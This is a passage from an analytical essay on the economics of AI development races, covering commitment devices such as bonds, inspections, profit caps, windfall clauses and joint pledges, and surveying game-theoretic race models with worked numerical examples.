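A firm can escape its bond if the others agree to release it. The three rivals would have no reason to do this for a lone cheat. But if each firm could also earn 20 from new customers by speeding up, as in an earlier version of the example, all four would prefer a fast race and could return one another's bonds, leaving the public in as much danger as before. Making forfeited bonds payable to a public body, and requiring its consent to any release, would prevent this unless the firms could persuade that body to agree. Mutual liability, under which firms share the cost of one another's accidents, also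 gives each firm a financial interest in how its rivals behave.

### Inspection by outsiders

Inspectors can detect a breach, but they often have no power to punish it. They are most useful to a lab that is telling the truth. Schelling observes that it is easier to prove a true claim than a false one, and that a person can prove his income with books audited by a reputable firm. A lab that is holding back could let inspectors examine its computing records, while a lab that is secretly racing would have to refuse or deceive them.

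The punishment for breaking the promise then has to come from customers, governments or rivals that start racing again. A lab might escape punishment by moving work to a site that the inspectors don't visit, or by choosing inspectors who depend on it for future contracts. Evaluators embedded in the lab would be harder to deceive than occasional visitors, but a lab that invited them voluntarily can ask them to leave.

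### Limits in the corporate charter

A company can also limit itself by giving control to people who do not profit from speed, or by capping its investors' returns. Schelling describes a similar arrangement in which a buyer's agent may spend no more than $16,000 and the board cannot meet again to raise the limit for several months.

OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, capped investors' returns when it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* reports that Microsoft, which initially invested $1 billion, could receive profits of up to 100 times that amount but had no seat on the nonprofit's board. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI presented the cap as a way to avoid an incentive to pursue unlimited profit and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous.

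In late 2024, investors made the cap expensive to keep by putting in $6.6 billion that would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more traditional business with no limit on profits. OpenAI then negotiated a new structure with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who accepted it in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the shares in a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider the interests of society as well as those of its shareholders. The corporation's board decides how to weigh those interests.

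Outsiders could observe this change, and OpenAI had to negotiate it with two attorneys general, so the old structure partly passed all three tests. But new investors were willing to pay for a different structure, and the officials agreed to it. This resembles the seller who pays to cancel the buyer's bet. The strength of a charter limit depends on how firmly the people who can block its removal defend it.

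### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI pledged to stop competing with a "value-aligned", safety-conscious rival and assist it. OpenAI said it would work out the specifics case by case, but that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the rival would build artificial general intelligence within two years. The pledge addressed the last stage of a race, when a lab that is slightly behind may be most tempted to skip safety work.

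If rivals believed the promise of help in OpenAI's Charter, a careful leader could take more time over safety without worrying that OpenAI would overtake it. But OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival shared its values, took safety seriously and was close enough to success, and it could avoid helping by finding that the rival failed any of these tests. The Charter gives a rival no way to claim the help and sets no penalty for refusing it.

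Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further, but he does not repeat the Charter's promise to stop competing. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, takes the omission to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. However, the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so OpenAI had neither renewed the promise nor clearly withdrawn it. Rivals have little reason to rely on a promise if the firm that made it can leave it in doubt without penalty.

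### Profit sharing that shrinks the prize

Firms would also have less reason to race if the winner kept less of the prize, the extra profit from arriving first. *The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that AI firms commit in advance to donate a significant part of any profits so large that they could not earn them without economically transformative breakthroughs in AI. In the race model of *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), firms that make this commitment compete for a smaller prize.

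Suppose that speeding up gives a firm an extra one percent chance of a windfall of 1,000, for an expected gain of 10, but adds danger that gives the firm an expected loss of 4. If the firm has to donate 60% of the windfall, its expected gain falls to 4, equal to its expected loss, and with a larger donation it would hold back. This assumes that the firm places no value on what the donation achieves. If it values each donated dollar at half a dollar, it still has an expected benefit of 5 when it donates the whole windfall, so it speeds up. In the 2021 model, "donation enmity" is the extent to which the causes conflict with the firm's values. In this example, the clause deters the firm most if the money goes to causes it cares little about, although the firm would probably be less willing to sign such a clause.

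Firms can commit to a windfall clause early at little expected cost, because a windfall still seems unlikely. For the same reason, the clause does little to slow competition for ordinary revenue. Auditors could check a firm's profits, and a court could enforce the clause if it were a binding contract. But the firm might avoid the clause by spending its profits on expansion before they reached the threshold, or investors might demand an end to it, as they did with OpenAI's profit cap.

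### Pledges that wait for other signatures

A firm that binds itself alone may lose business to its rivals. An assurance contract avoids this because it takes effect only when enough others have signed.

In the four-firm example with a private stake of 400, suppose each firm can sign a pledge to hold back that binds only if all four sign. If any firm refuses, the pledge has no effect, all four speed up, and each expects to lose 16, so a firm that signed is no worse off than if it had refused. If all four sign and keep the pledge, none of them loses anything. No firm can free ride by refusing, because its refusal releases the others.

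If the agreement needs only three of the four firms to sign, each signer expects to lose 7.3, which is still better than losing 16. But the firm outside gains 6, so every firm would like to be the one that doesn't sign. Requiring all four signatures removes this temptation but lets a single firm block the agreement. Firms that expect another to refuse may not bother to sign, since their signatures would make no difference.

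The contract settles who goes first, but it does not make firms keep their word afterwards. Once all four have signed, each would gain 6 by secretly speeding up, so the pledge still needs inspectors and a penalty. Schelling also suggests dividing a large exchange into small steps. If two people each agree to give the Red Cross a million dollars if the other does too, either might cheat after the other has paid. If they take turns making small payments, neither risks more than one payment. Labs could similarly hold back for a month at a time and keep holding back only after checking on one another. This would work less well if a single month's training run could give a lab a decisive lead.

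A joint pledge also carries a legal risk. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, over an alleged agreement to slow AI. The consumers cite the companies' own public statements as evidence. If courts treated such a pledge as illegal, the signers could not ask a judge to enforce it.

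### When a promise binds a firm to the wrong act

A promise that a firm cannot break may stop it from doing the right thing when the facts change. A lab that had sworn never to train a more capable model might later need one to repair security flaws or contain a dangerous system built elsewhere. OpenAI maintains in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. Altman argues more broadly that a company facing an unpredictable future has to be prepared to change its position as it learns more. He recalls that OpenAI was once nervous about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, a worry he now considers misplaced.

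There is a good argument against promises without exceptions, but it does not show that a lab should be free to change its mind whenever it likes. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* describes a rule as a plan of response that a policymaker specifies in advance. Kydland and Prescott allow for plans that depend on observable events, and for arrangements that make rules slow to change "in all but emergency situations". They also prefer simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker breaks one.

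Suppose there is a one in ten chance that an outsider releases a system that only more capable models could contain. If that happens, the four firms gain nothing by holding back, and each loses 50. A pledge with no exceptions is then worth 0.9 × 16 − 0.1 × 50, or 9.4, to each firm. If the chance is one in four, the pledge is worth −0.5, and the firms are better off without it. An exception that applied only in such an emergency would raise these values to 14.4 and 12.

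The exception is much less useful if each firm can decide when it applies. A firm that gains 6 by speeding up has a reason to see an emergency where there is none, and its rivals know this. Schelling warns that visible loopholes make a commitment less believable. Competitor clauses in labs' safety frameworks let a lab relax its safeguards if rivals do not match them. These clauses are open to the same objection when the lab itself judges whether rivals have done so. A decision by an outside panel with no stake in the race would be more believable, although the panel could make mistakes or take too long.

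A notice period would be a further safeguard. Kydland and Prescott suggest that new rules for economic policy might take effect only after two years. That is probably too long for AI, but even 90 days' notice would give rivals and regulators time to respond before a lab sped up.

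## Race models in which each firm chooses its speed once

A firm that considers slowing down has to judge how much danger its own speed adds and how its rivals will respond. Economists use race models to study both questions. In the simplest models, each firm chooses a speed or a level of safety once, at the same time as its rivals. The modeller then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no firm could do better by changing only its own.

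### Cutting safety to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) built the first such model of AI in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability and chooses how much of it to give up for safety. The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety, wins the race, and the winner's level of safety is the probability that no disaster follows. Each team also has a level of enmity, which is how much it minds a rival's safe success. A team with full enmity regards a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* later used the same model to study promises to give away the winner's profits.

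Suppose two teams with full enmity draw their capabilities at random between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. Each does best by choosing a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If a third team joins, each cuts its safety level to one third, and the chance of disaster rises to 67 percent.

Knowing a rival's capability has a similar effect. If two teams know each other's capabilities as well as their own, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead, because with any more safety the runner-up could drop its own precautions and win. The average lead is one third, so the chance of disaster is again 67 percent. Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that extra teams and extra enmity can increase the danger, and that information also increases it. This complicates a common safety rule, because the inspections that reassure labs about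 one another could also show a lagging lab how much safety it would have to give up to catch the leader.

### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) sets out the Chicago model, in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. Spending on safety lowers the risk of what the paper calls doom, but delays artificial general intelligence (AGI).

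A simpler race with invented numbers shows why more firms increase the danger. Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all spending on speed, and the chance that its AI causes a disaster equals the fraction of its own budget that it spends on speed. A safe win is worth 100 and every other outcome is worth nothing. With two firms, each spends a third of its budget on speed, so the chance of disaster is 33 percent. The chance rises to 40 percent with three firms and 43 percent with four. When there are more firms, each has a smaller chance of winning, so a given increase in speed improves that chance by a larger proportion.

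Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that even when the industry's total resources are fixed, dividing them among more firms shifts more of them towards speed. Breaking up a large lab could therefore make the race riskier.

In the same example, one firm's commitment can slow another. If one of the two firms binds itself to spend only 25 percent of its budget on speed, its rival has less reason to fear coming second and cuts its own spending on speed from 33 to 31 percent. The chance of disaster falls to 28 percent. The committed firm's expected payoff rises from 33.3 to 33.5, and its rival's rises to 38.2. But if the committed firm bound itself to 10 percent, its payoff would drop to 27. A firm can therefore gain from modest restraint, but it would need some other motive to go much further.

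Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size. Building AGI has a positive expected value for a firm if there are fewer firms than this, and a negative one if there are more. The firms race even when the expected value is negative.

Suppose five equal firms are racing to build AGI. A safe win is worth 100 to the winner, and whichever firm wins has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm 300. A firm certain to win would expect to gain 70 from success and lose 90 from disaster, for a total of −20. If a firm drops out, one of the other four will win with the same 30 percent chance of disaster, so it still expects to lose 90. Staying in gives it a one in five chance of winning, which raises its expected result from −90 to −76. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that firms "may as well participate", since a catastrophe would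 affect them whether or not they were in the market. All five would prefer that nobody built AGI, but no firm gains by dropping out on its own.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also make it safer if the market is below the critical size, but more dangerous if it is above. A limit on chips could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with very few labs. UChicago Harris reports that Dziuda favours combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain, and that a cautious public project could also encourage private firms to slow down. This advice is hard to apply to the three to six existing frontier labs because nobody has measured how much they value winning or how much danger they face, and the critical size depends partly on both.

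### How much safety must a month of delay buy?

Gan derives how much danger must fall for a lab to accept one more month of delay. The model covers a takeoff period, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab chooses a constant share of its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) for capability research. It puts 5 percent into safety research and uses the rest to serve customers.

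Compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do. A slower lab therefore has more compute by the time it reaches each stage, which makes up for part of the delay. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent extends the takeoff period only from 18 to 22.1 months.

Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, *H*, which adds up the risk from each month. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*), so an *H* of 1.39 gives a probability of 75 percent. Delay raises *H* because labs spend more months running dangerous models, but it also lowers *H* because they learn more about safety before they reach the most dangerous ones. A year of safety research at the baseline rate cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. The value of a month, *V*, is the net reduction in *H* from one more month of delay. If *V* is 5 percent, the month lowers *H* by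 0.05.

Under a common rule, all the labs arrive at the same time. One of them will win the prize at any speed, so the group's only loss from delay is that its profits come later. The group should accept another month of delay as long as *V* ≥ *r*, where *r* is the monthly discount rate, the fraction of its value that a payoff loses when it comes a month later.

A racing lab makes a different calculation. If there are *N* labs, it maximises

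ln *U* = −(*H*₁ + … + *H*ₙ)/*N* − *rT* + ln(*Πp* + *B*).

Here *H*₁ to *H*ₙ are the hazards of all *N* labs, *T* is the lab's own arrival date, *Π* is the prize and *p* is the lab's chance of winning it. *B* is what the lab keeps if it survives without the prize. One month of delay has three effects:

1. The lab's own hazard falls by *V*, but the lab accounts for only one *N*th of the industry's hazard. Its benefit is therefore *V*/*N*.
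2. Its profits arrive a month later, which costs it *r*.
3. It becomes less likely to win the prize. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by *e*^*κ*, so *κ* measures how much the market rewards an early arrival. When all labs are level, *p* is 1/*N* and a month's delay lowers it by *κ*(*N* − 1)/*N*². If *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, *Π*/(*Π* + *NB*), this costs the lab *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*.

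The lab accepts the delay if the benefit at least covers both costs. Multiplying through by *N* gives

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Gan uses three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a *κ* of 0.075 and a prize share of 0.5. The first term is 3 × 0.25%, or 0.75%, and the second is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%. A racing lab therefore accepts a month of delay only if it reduces hazard by at least about 8.3%, compared with 0.25% under the common rule. If a month of delay would reduce hazard by 5%, all three labs would be better off delaying together, yet each would refuse to delay alone.

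Gan's scenario gives these results:

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
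| Four labs race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

### Assumptions behind the numbers

The inputs are scenario assumptions, not estimates of what labs are doing or how dangerous AI is. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes the discount rate and the prize share, then chooses *κ* so that racing labs spend 50 percent of their compute on research. The first row of the table is therefore an input, not evidence that real labs are racing this fast. The model shows how far a common rule would depart from such a race, if one were under way.

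The gap is smaller if AI is less dangerous. When Gan sets the probability of catastrophe in a race at 25 percent, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, and a racing lab accepts a month of delay only for a hazard reduction of at least 1.7 percent, still about seven times what the common rule requires. If the probability in a race is below roughly 11.8 percent, no value of *κ* makes labs choose the assumed 50 percent research share. In surveys, AI researchers give median probabilities of catastrophe of 5 to 10 percent, below this limit. Gan reasonably argues that the probability should be higher for a full-speed takeoff than for AI in general, but the right number remains unknown.

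The benefit of delay also depends on how quickly safety research progresses. If labs learned nothing about safety over time, a slower takeoff would only expose everyone to dangerous models for longer, and in Gan's scenario labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

The 69-month result is especially hard to take literally. It would require labs to spend almost nothing on capability research for nearly six years while their compute grew about 2,900-fold, even though they buy much of their compute for that research. The version with a 12-month limit is easier to imagine and reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent.

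### How much of the race comes from the prize?

Labs in Gan's model race because arriving first gives a lab a better chance of the prize and because each lab counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds. How much the prize matters depends on which cause one removes first.

Removing the prize for speed, so that speed no longer affects who wins, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent. The common rule would lower it to 6 percent, so removing the prize achieves 63 of the 69 percentage points, or 91 percent of the gap. If each lab first has to count all the hazard from its own research, perhaps because it must compensate its rivals, the probability falls to 33 percent. Removing the prize then closes only the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent of the gap.

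The answers differ because the two causes reinforce each other. A lab that counts only a third of its hazard needs three times as much safety from a month of delay to offset any private gain from speed, including better odds of winning the prize. On average, the two calculations attribute 65 percent of the gap to the prize, or 44 percent in the scenario with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe. So competition for the lead may be the main reason for the race, but Gan's model doesn't establish that it is.

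### One lab slows down, or all labs spend more on safety

Restraint by one lab lowers the risk much less than a common rule does. If one of the three labs cuts its research to the 0.06 percent that the common rule would require, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction under the common rule. If one lab cuts its research to 10 percent, the others slow to 46 percent and the probability is 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three made the same cut.

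Rivals might respond to a lab's restraint by speeding up. When one lab slows, each rival becomes more likely to win. Going faster may then improve a rival's odds by more than before, but the rival also has more to lose in a catastrophe. For small changes from an even race among *N* labs, Gan finds that rivals slow down if *Π*/*B*, the ratio of the prize to what a lab would keep without it, is greater than *N*(*N* − 2). This is always true with two labs. With three, the ratio must be greater than three, and with four, greater than eight. Gan's baseline lies exactly on the boundary, so rivals would not react to a very small slowdown. Rivals are therefore most likely to follow a careful lab when there are few labs and the prize is very large.

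A government could instead require all labs to spend more on safety without limiting their speed. If every lab must raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, racing labs increase their research from 50 to 75 percent of compute. The probability of catastrophe falls to 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent if a common rule also limited speed. Better safety makes each month of delay less valuable, but a lab still gains as much as before by arriving early, so it speeds up.

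Gan finds a similar offset if safety research becomes 25 percent more productive. If labs kept their original speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Instead, they raise their research share to 61 percent, which brings the probability back up to 66 percent and cancels about a quarter of the improvement. Gan draws the same conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, because its audits leave labs free to choose their speed.

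But the offset is only partial. Compulsory safety spending cuts the probability of catastrophe by 21 percentage points, slightly more than one lab achieves by almost stopping its research. The model may also exaggerate how far labs can speed up. A lab that spends 25 percent of its compute on safety and 75 percent on research has none left to serve customers. Gan leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoffs, but real labs need it to pay for their chips.

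### Publishing research to remove the prize

Labs could also slow down if each published its capability findings immediately. In Gan's ideal version of open source, all labs then share a single frontier, so speed no longer improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. Each lab's research also changes everyone's arrival date and the shared hazard in the same proportion. A lab therefore weighs the full hazard against what it loses by waiting, and accepts a month of delay when *V* ≥ *r*, just as it would under a common rule.

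This works only if labs publish everything immediately. If they publish after three months, for example, a head start of that length still improves a lab's odds by about 25 percent at Gan's value of *κ*. Labs could also keep their best results private, and foreign rivals could use whatever the labs published. Gan's result describes what labs would do once everyone publishes, and does not show that any lab would choose to start publishing. A lab that published alone would help its rivals catch up, so the labs would probably need a rule requiring all of them to publish.

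### Why the size of the disaster can drop out

In Gan's model, a lab that slows down removes some of the danger. Tan considers a race in which it does not. Let *a* be the chance that the AI is safe, *V* the value of a safe AI, *D* each player's loss from a disaster and *I* the cost of deployment. The player who comes second receives a share *S* of the value. The expected payoffs are

Moving first: (1 − *S*)*aV* − (1 − *a*)*D* − *I*

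Coming second: *SaV* − (1 − *a*)*D*

Subtracting one payoff from the other cancels the shared loss (1 − *a*)*D* and leaves (1 − 2*S*)*aV* − *I*. A player moves first whenever this difference is positive, however large *D* is.

For example, suppose *a* is one half, *V* is 100, *I* is 10 and the second player receives nothing. If *D* is 500, moving first gives −210 and coming second gives −250. If *D* is 5,000, the payoffs are −2,460 and −2,500. Moving first is better by 40 in both cases, although both players would prefer that nobody deployed. When *D* is 500, deployment has a positive expected value only if the AI is worth more than 520, but a player who fears coming second deploys once it is worth more than 20.

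Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive if its enemy also refrains. The loss from nuclear war counts only against striking, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. In Tan's AI race, waiting offers no such protection because the rival will deploy anyway.

A player would lose less by waiting if the second player's share, *S*, were larger. If *S* rises from zero to 45 percent, the value at which a player deploys rises from 20 to 200. At 50 percent, neither player gains by moving first.

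A player who thinks that its own AI is safer than its rival's has more reason to hurry. Tan calls this additional incentive the saviour premium. It equals *D* multiplied by the difference between the two AIs' chances of being safe. If a lab thinks that its AI has a 55 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has 50 percent, the premium is 25 when *D* is 500 and 250 when *D* is 5,000. A worse disaster then makes the lab more eager to deploy. Tan interprets public statements by the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples of this reasoning. If two labs each believe that they are the safer one, both may hurry to prevent the other from deploying first, although at most one of them can be right.

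### Cooperation that makes labs faster

Labs might cooperate by sharing compute, data or ideas about model design, and so reach dangerous capabilities sooner. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) extends Tan's model to such deals and shows that they increase the expected damage unless the labs pay for it. A deal makes each lab's AI more valuable, so each lab deploys earlier and has less time for safety research.

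Kapelko proposes a voluntary regulator that finds labs suitable partners and charges a fee equal to the expected damage from each deal. This is a Pigouvian charge, which makes people pay for the harm they cause others. Suppose two labs would gain 20 in total from a deal that brings deployment forward by three months, and each lost month of safety research adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would cost 1,000. The fee is 30, so the labs abandon the deal. If the disaster would cost only 400, they go ahead, pay 12 and keep 8.

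The regulator would spend the fees on safety research. But some safety research also makes models more capable, and if too much of the money funds such work, additional deals do more harm than good. Labs could also avoid the fee by dealing directly with partners they had met through the regulator. Kapelko argues that the threat of exclusion from later deals would discourage this, particularly in a small industry where each lab expects to use the service often. The regulator would still have to estimate the damage from each deal, and labs would have a strong incentive to understate it.

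Kapelko's warning and Gan's result that open publication slows labs down rest on different assumptions about shared research. Gan assumes that pooling findings does not make research more productive, so three labs that each spend 50 percent of their compute on shared research advance no faster than one lab that does the same. Kapelko assumes that labs achieve more by combining what they have. In practice, publication would probably both weaken the race for the lead and make each hour of research more useful. Neither model shows which effect would be larger.

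### Where the models disagree

The models have conflicting implications for how many labs there should be. In Gan's main version, the industry's total hazard at a given speed does not depend on the number of labs. Each extra lab makes the others race harder, because they have one more rival to beat and each takes into account a smaller share of the hazard. If each lab instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, the effect of competition for the prize peaks at three labs. Individual labs may then slow down as others join, although total risk still rises with each addition from one lab to five.

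Mattias Polborn, a co-author of *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reached a different result in an earlier model (Polborn 2025). In that model, danger arises once there are at least two players, but further players reduce recklessness. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium, and all players choose the same level. Limiting the number of labs would therefore do little good, but restraining the most reckless one could slow all of them. Before allowing labs to merge for the sake of safety, a government would need to know how their risks combine.

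The models also differ on what makes AI safer. In the models of Armstrong and of Bueno de Mesquita, safety comes from effort that a firm could have spent on speed. In Gan and Tan's model, it also comes from time, as researchers learn more. If effort matters most, a minimum level of safety spending could achieve much of what a common rule is meant to achieve, but if time matters most, firms have to slow down.

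None of these models lets a lab change its speed after seeing what the others have done. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* removes this restriction by letting two firms choose their speed at every date.

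## Models in which firms watch each other and respond

A firm that can see how fast its rivals are moving can make its own restraint depend on theirs. Economists study this conditional restraint with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice each period and remember what the others did. A firm tempted to break an agreement must then weigh what it gains now against what it loses once the others react.

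### The threat of a future race

Suppose the four firms in the earlier example, each with a private stake of 400, choose in every period whether to race or hold back. Each gets 0 in a period if all hold back and −16 if all race, while a firm that races alone gets 6. If the game lasted one period, every firm would race. With repeated play, they could instead follow a plan that game theorists call a grim trigger, in which all four hold back until one of them races, and then all race in every later period.

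Let *δ* be the weight a firm gives to the next period compared with this one. If *δ* is 0.9, a gain of 10 next period is worth 9 now. A firm that breaks the agreement gets 6 now and −16 in each later period, so it holds back if

6 − 16(*δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ + …) ≤ 0, which means *δ* ≥ 6/22, or about 0.27.

Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, a preprint on the race to build artificial general intelligence, gives the general condition

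*δ* ≥ (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *P*),

where *C* is a firm's payoff from cooperating, *D* its payoff from a breach and *P* its payoff in the race that follows. The threat is believable because a firm that expects the others to race does best by racing too. For the same reason, racing in every period is also an equilibrium, so patience makes restraint possible without guaranteeing it.

The weight *δ* depends on both a firm's patience and how likely it thinks the competition is to continue. If a firm values next period's money at 95 percent of today's and sees a 70 percent chance that the competition will still be going on, its *δ* is about 0.67.

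An endless race would also hurt the three firms that had kept their word, so they would be tempted to forgive the cheat. If *δ* is at least 0.375, a shorter punishment is enough, because one period of racing cancels the gain from a breach, and the firms can then resume holding back. However, that one period adds four percentage points to the chance of disaster and 4,000 to the outside world's expected loss, so the firms enforce their agreement with a threat that would mostly harm other people.

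### Slow detection and decisive leads

If the others need four periods to discover a breach, the cheating firm earns 6 in each of those periods before the race begins. The condition becomes *δ*⁴ ≥ 6/22, so *δ* must be at least 0.72. The punishment also has to last longer. When *δ* is 0.9, one period of racing deters a breach that the others notice immediately, but three periods of racing are needed to deter a breach that they notice after four periods.

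Inspectors may also miss a breach. Young assumes that an audit catches a cheat 80 percent of the time. If inspectors audit all four firms in every period, the required *δ* rises from 0.27 to 0.32. If they audit one firm at random, they catch a given cheat only 20 percent of the time, and the required *δ* rises to 0.65. Young's own condition doesn't account for missed breaches, because it comes from a theorem for games in which everyone sees every move.

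False alarms are also a problem. If inspectors have a five percent chance each month of wrongly reporting a breach, and any report makes the firms race permanently, there is a 71 percent chance that the firms will be racing within two years.

The threat fails completely if a breach is certain to win the race for good, because there is no later race in which to punish the cheat. Greater patience then makes cheating more attractive, because the lead lasts. If success is uncertain, the threat can still work. Suppose *δ* is 0.9, so that endless racing is worth −144 to a firm. A permanent lead is worth 200. If a breach has a one in four chance of producing such a lead, it is worth 6 + 50 − 108, or −52, and the firm holds back. If the chance is one in two, the breach is worth 34, and the firm cheats.

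A pause may become easier to break as it goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries whose computing power keeps growing. As it grows, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other country less time to respond. In Gan's example, the countries can sustain the pause until month 18.9. Verified and matching safety research extends this to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. Firms that kept buying chips during a pause would have the same problem.

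### Pacing along a safety threshold

The four-firm game restarts each period, but AI capability builds up and a real disaster could end the competition. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, includes both features. Its two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1, which they can change at any moment. A safety threshold, representing what safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a constant rate *g* between 0 and 1. A firm at full speed therefore advances faster than the threshold, while a firm at speed *g* advances at the same rate, which is called pacing.

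The danger depends only on the more capable firm's position. If that firm is above the threshold, both firms face a common hazard, *λ*, of a disaster that permanently ends their profits; otherwise there is no danger. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate *β*. When both race, each firm's profit therefore grows at *α* − *β*.

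If the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold, and *r* is the rate at which firms discount future profits, the value of each dollar of current annual profit for two firms starting level on the threshold is

Both pace: 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

Both race: 1/(*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)).

If *r* is 0.10, *α* − *β* is 0.04 and *g* is 0.5, pacing is worth 12.5. Racing is worth 14.3 at a hazard of 1 percent a year, 12.5 at 2 percent and 11.1 at 3 percent. The firms jointly prefer pacing when the hazard exceeds 2 percent a year.

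What they do in equilibrium depends on *α* and *β* separately. Suppose *α* is 0.08 and *β* is 0.04.

| Condition | Hazard in the example | Which of the two strategies is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| *λ* < (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 2% a year | Only racing |
| (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) ≤ *λ* ≤ (1 − *g*)*α* | 2% to 4% a year | Racing and pacing |
| *λ* > (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 4% a year | Only pacing |

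The lower limit is what each firm loses on balance when both slow down. Each gives up 4 percent a year of growth from its own progress but avoids losing 2 percent a year to its rival's, for a net loss of 2 percent a year. If the hazard is below this, either firm can do better by racing, whatever the other does.

The upper limit is the full 4 percent that a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival always races. If the firm is ahead, it gets a safe period in return, because it can stay on the threshold until the rival catches up. When the hazard is above 4 percent, this period is worth the loss, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between 2 and 4 percent, the firms are in an assurance game.

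In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that falls behind races until it catches up, so a rival that jumps ahead cannot count on keeping its lead. A grim trigger can also sustain pacing in the middle range, starting from the same lower limit.

A higher hazard makes pacing more likely, and so does faster safety progress. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the two limits fall from 2 and 4 percent to 1 and 2 percent, because a firm gives up less growth by staying level with safety. Patience doesn't affect these limits when the hazard is constant. If the hazard grows with the firms' distance above the threshold, more patient firms are more willing to pace, because they care more about the dangerous later stages of a race. When the hazard rises in proportion to that distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

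Firms that are already well above the threshold may race even when the hazard is high enough for pacing, because their profits would stop growing and the danger would continue while they waited for safety to catch up. In the example with a 3 percent hazard, two level firms would wait up to about 2.6 years, but would race on if safety needed longer. With a 6 percent hazard, they would wait up to 6.9 years. This matters for AI because nobody knows how far today's models are above such a threshold, if they are above it at all.

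In the example, both firms race when the hazard is 1.5 percent a year, although racing creates a 14 percent chance of disaster in the first ten years. If *r* + *λ* is less than *α* and the hazard is in the middle range, the firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. Cooperation between firms can therefore be more dangerous than pacing.

### When rivals cannot see inside the lab

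A lab can train a powerful model months before releasing it, and rivals may not know about the model until the release. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this with a delay, *L*, between developing a capability and deploying it. During the delay, a firm that breaks away can build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival responds. If the rival then races for ever, it can stop the lead from growing but cannot close it.

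With a constant hazard, racing in secret is worth

*B*(*L*) = 1/*k* − (1/*k* − 1/*m*)*e*^(−*kL*),

where *k* = *r* + *λ* − *α* + *βg* and *m* = *r* + *λ* − *α* + *β*. In the example with a 3 percent hazard, this is 11.1 if there is no delay, the same as when both firms race. It rises towards 14.3 as the delay grows. Once it passes 12.5, the value of pacing, firms can no longer sustain pacing.

The longest delay at which they can sustain it depends on the hazard and on how strongly firms' progress affects one another's profits:

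| Hazard above the threshold | *α* = 8%, *β* = 4% | *α* = 14%, *β* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2% a year | 1.3 years | 6 months |
| 3% a year | 8.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 5% a year | Any delay | 10 years |

Firms value joint pacing equally in both columns because *α* − *β* is the same. The stronger rivalry in the second column makes a secret lead more valuable. The rates are invented, and if the hazard, the discount rate and both profit rates were ten times higher, the delays would be ten times shorter.

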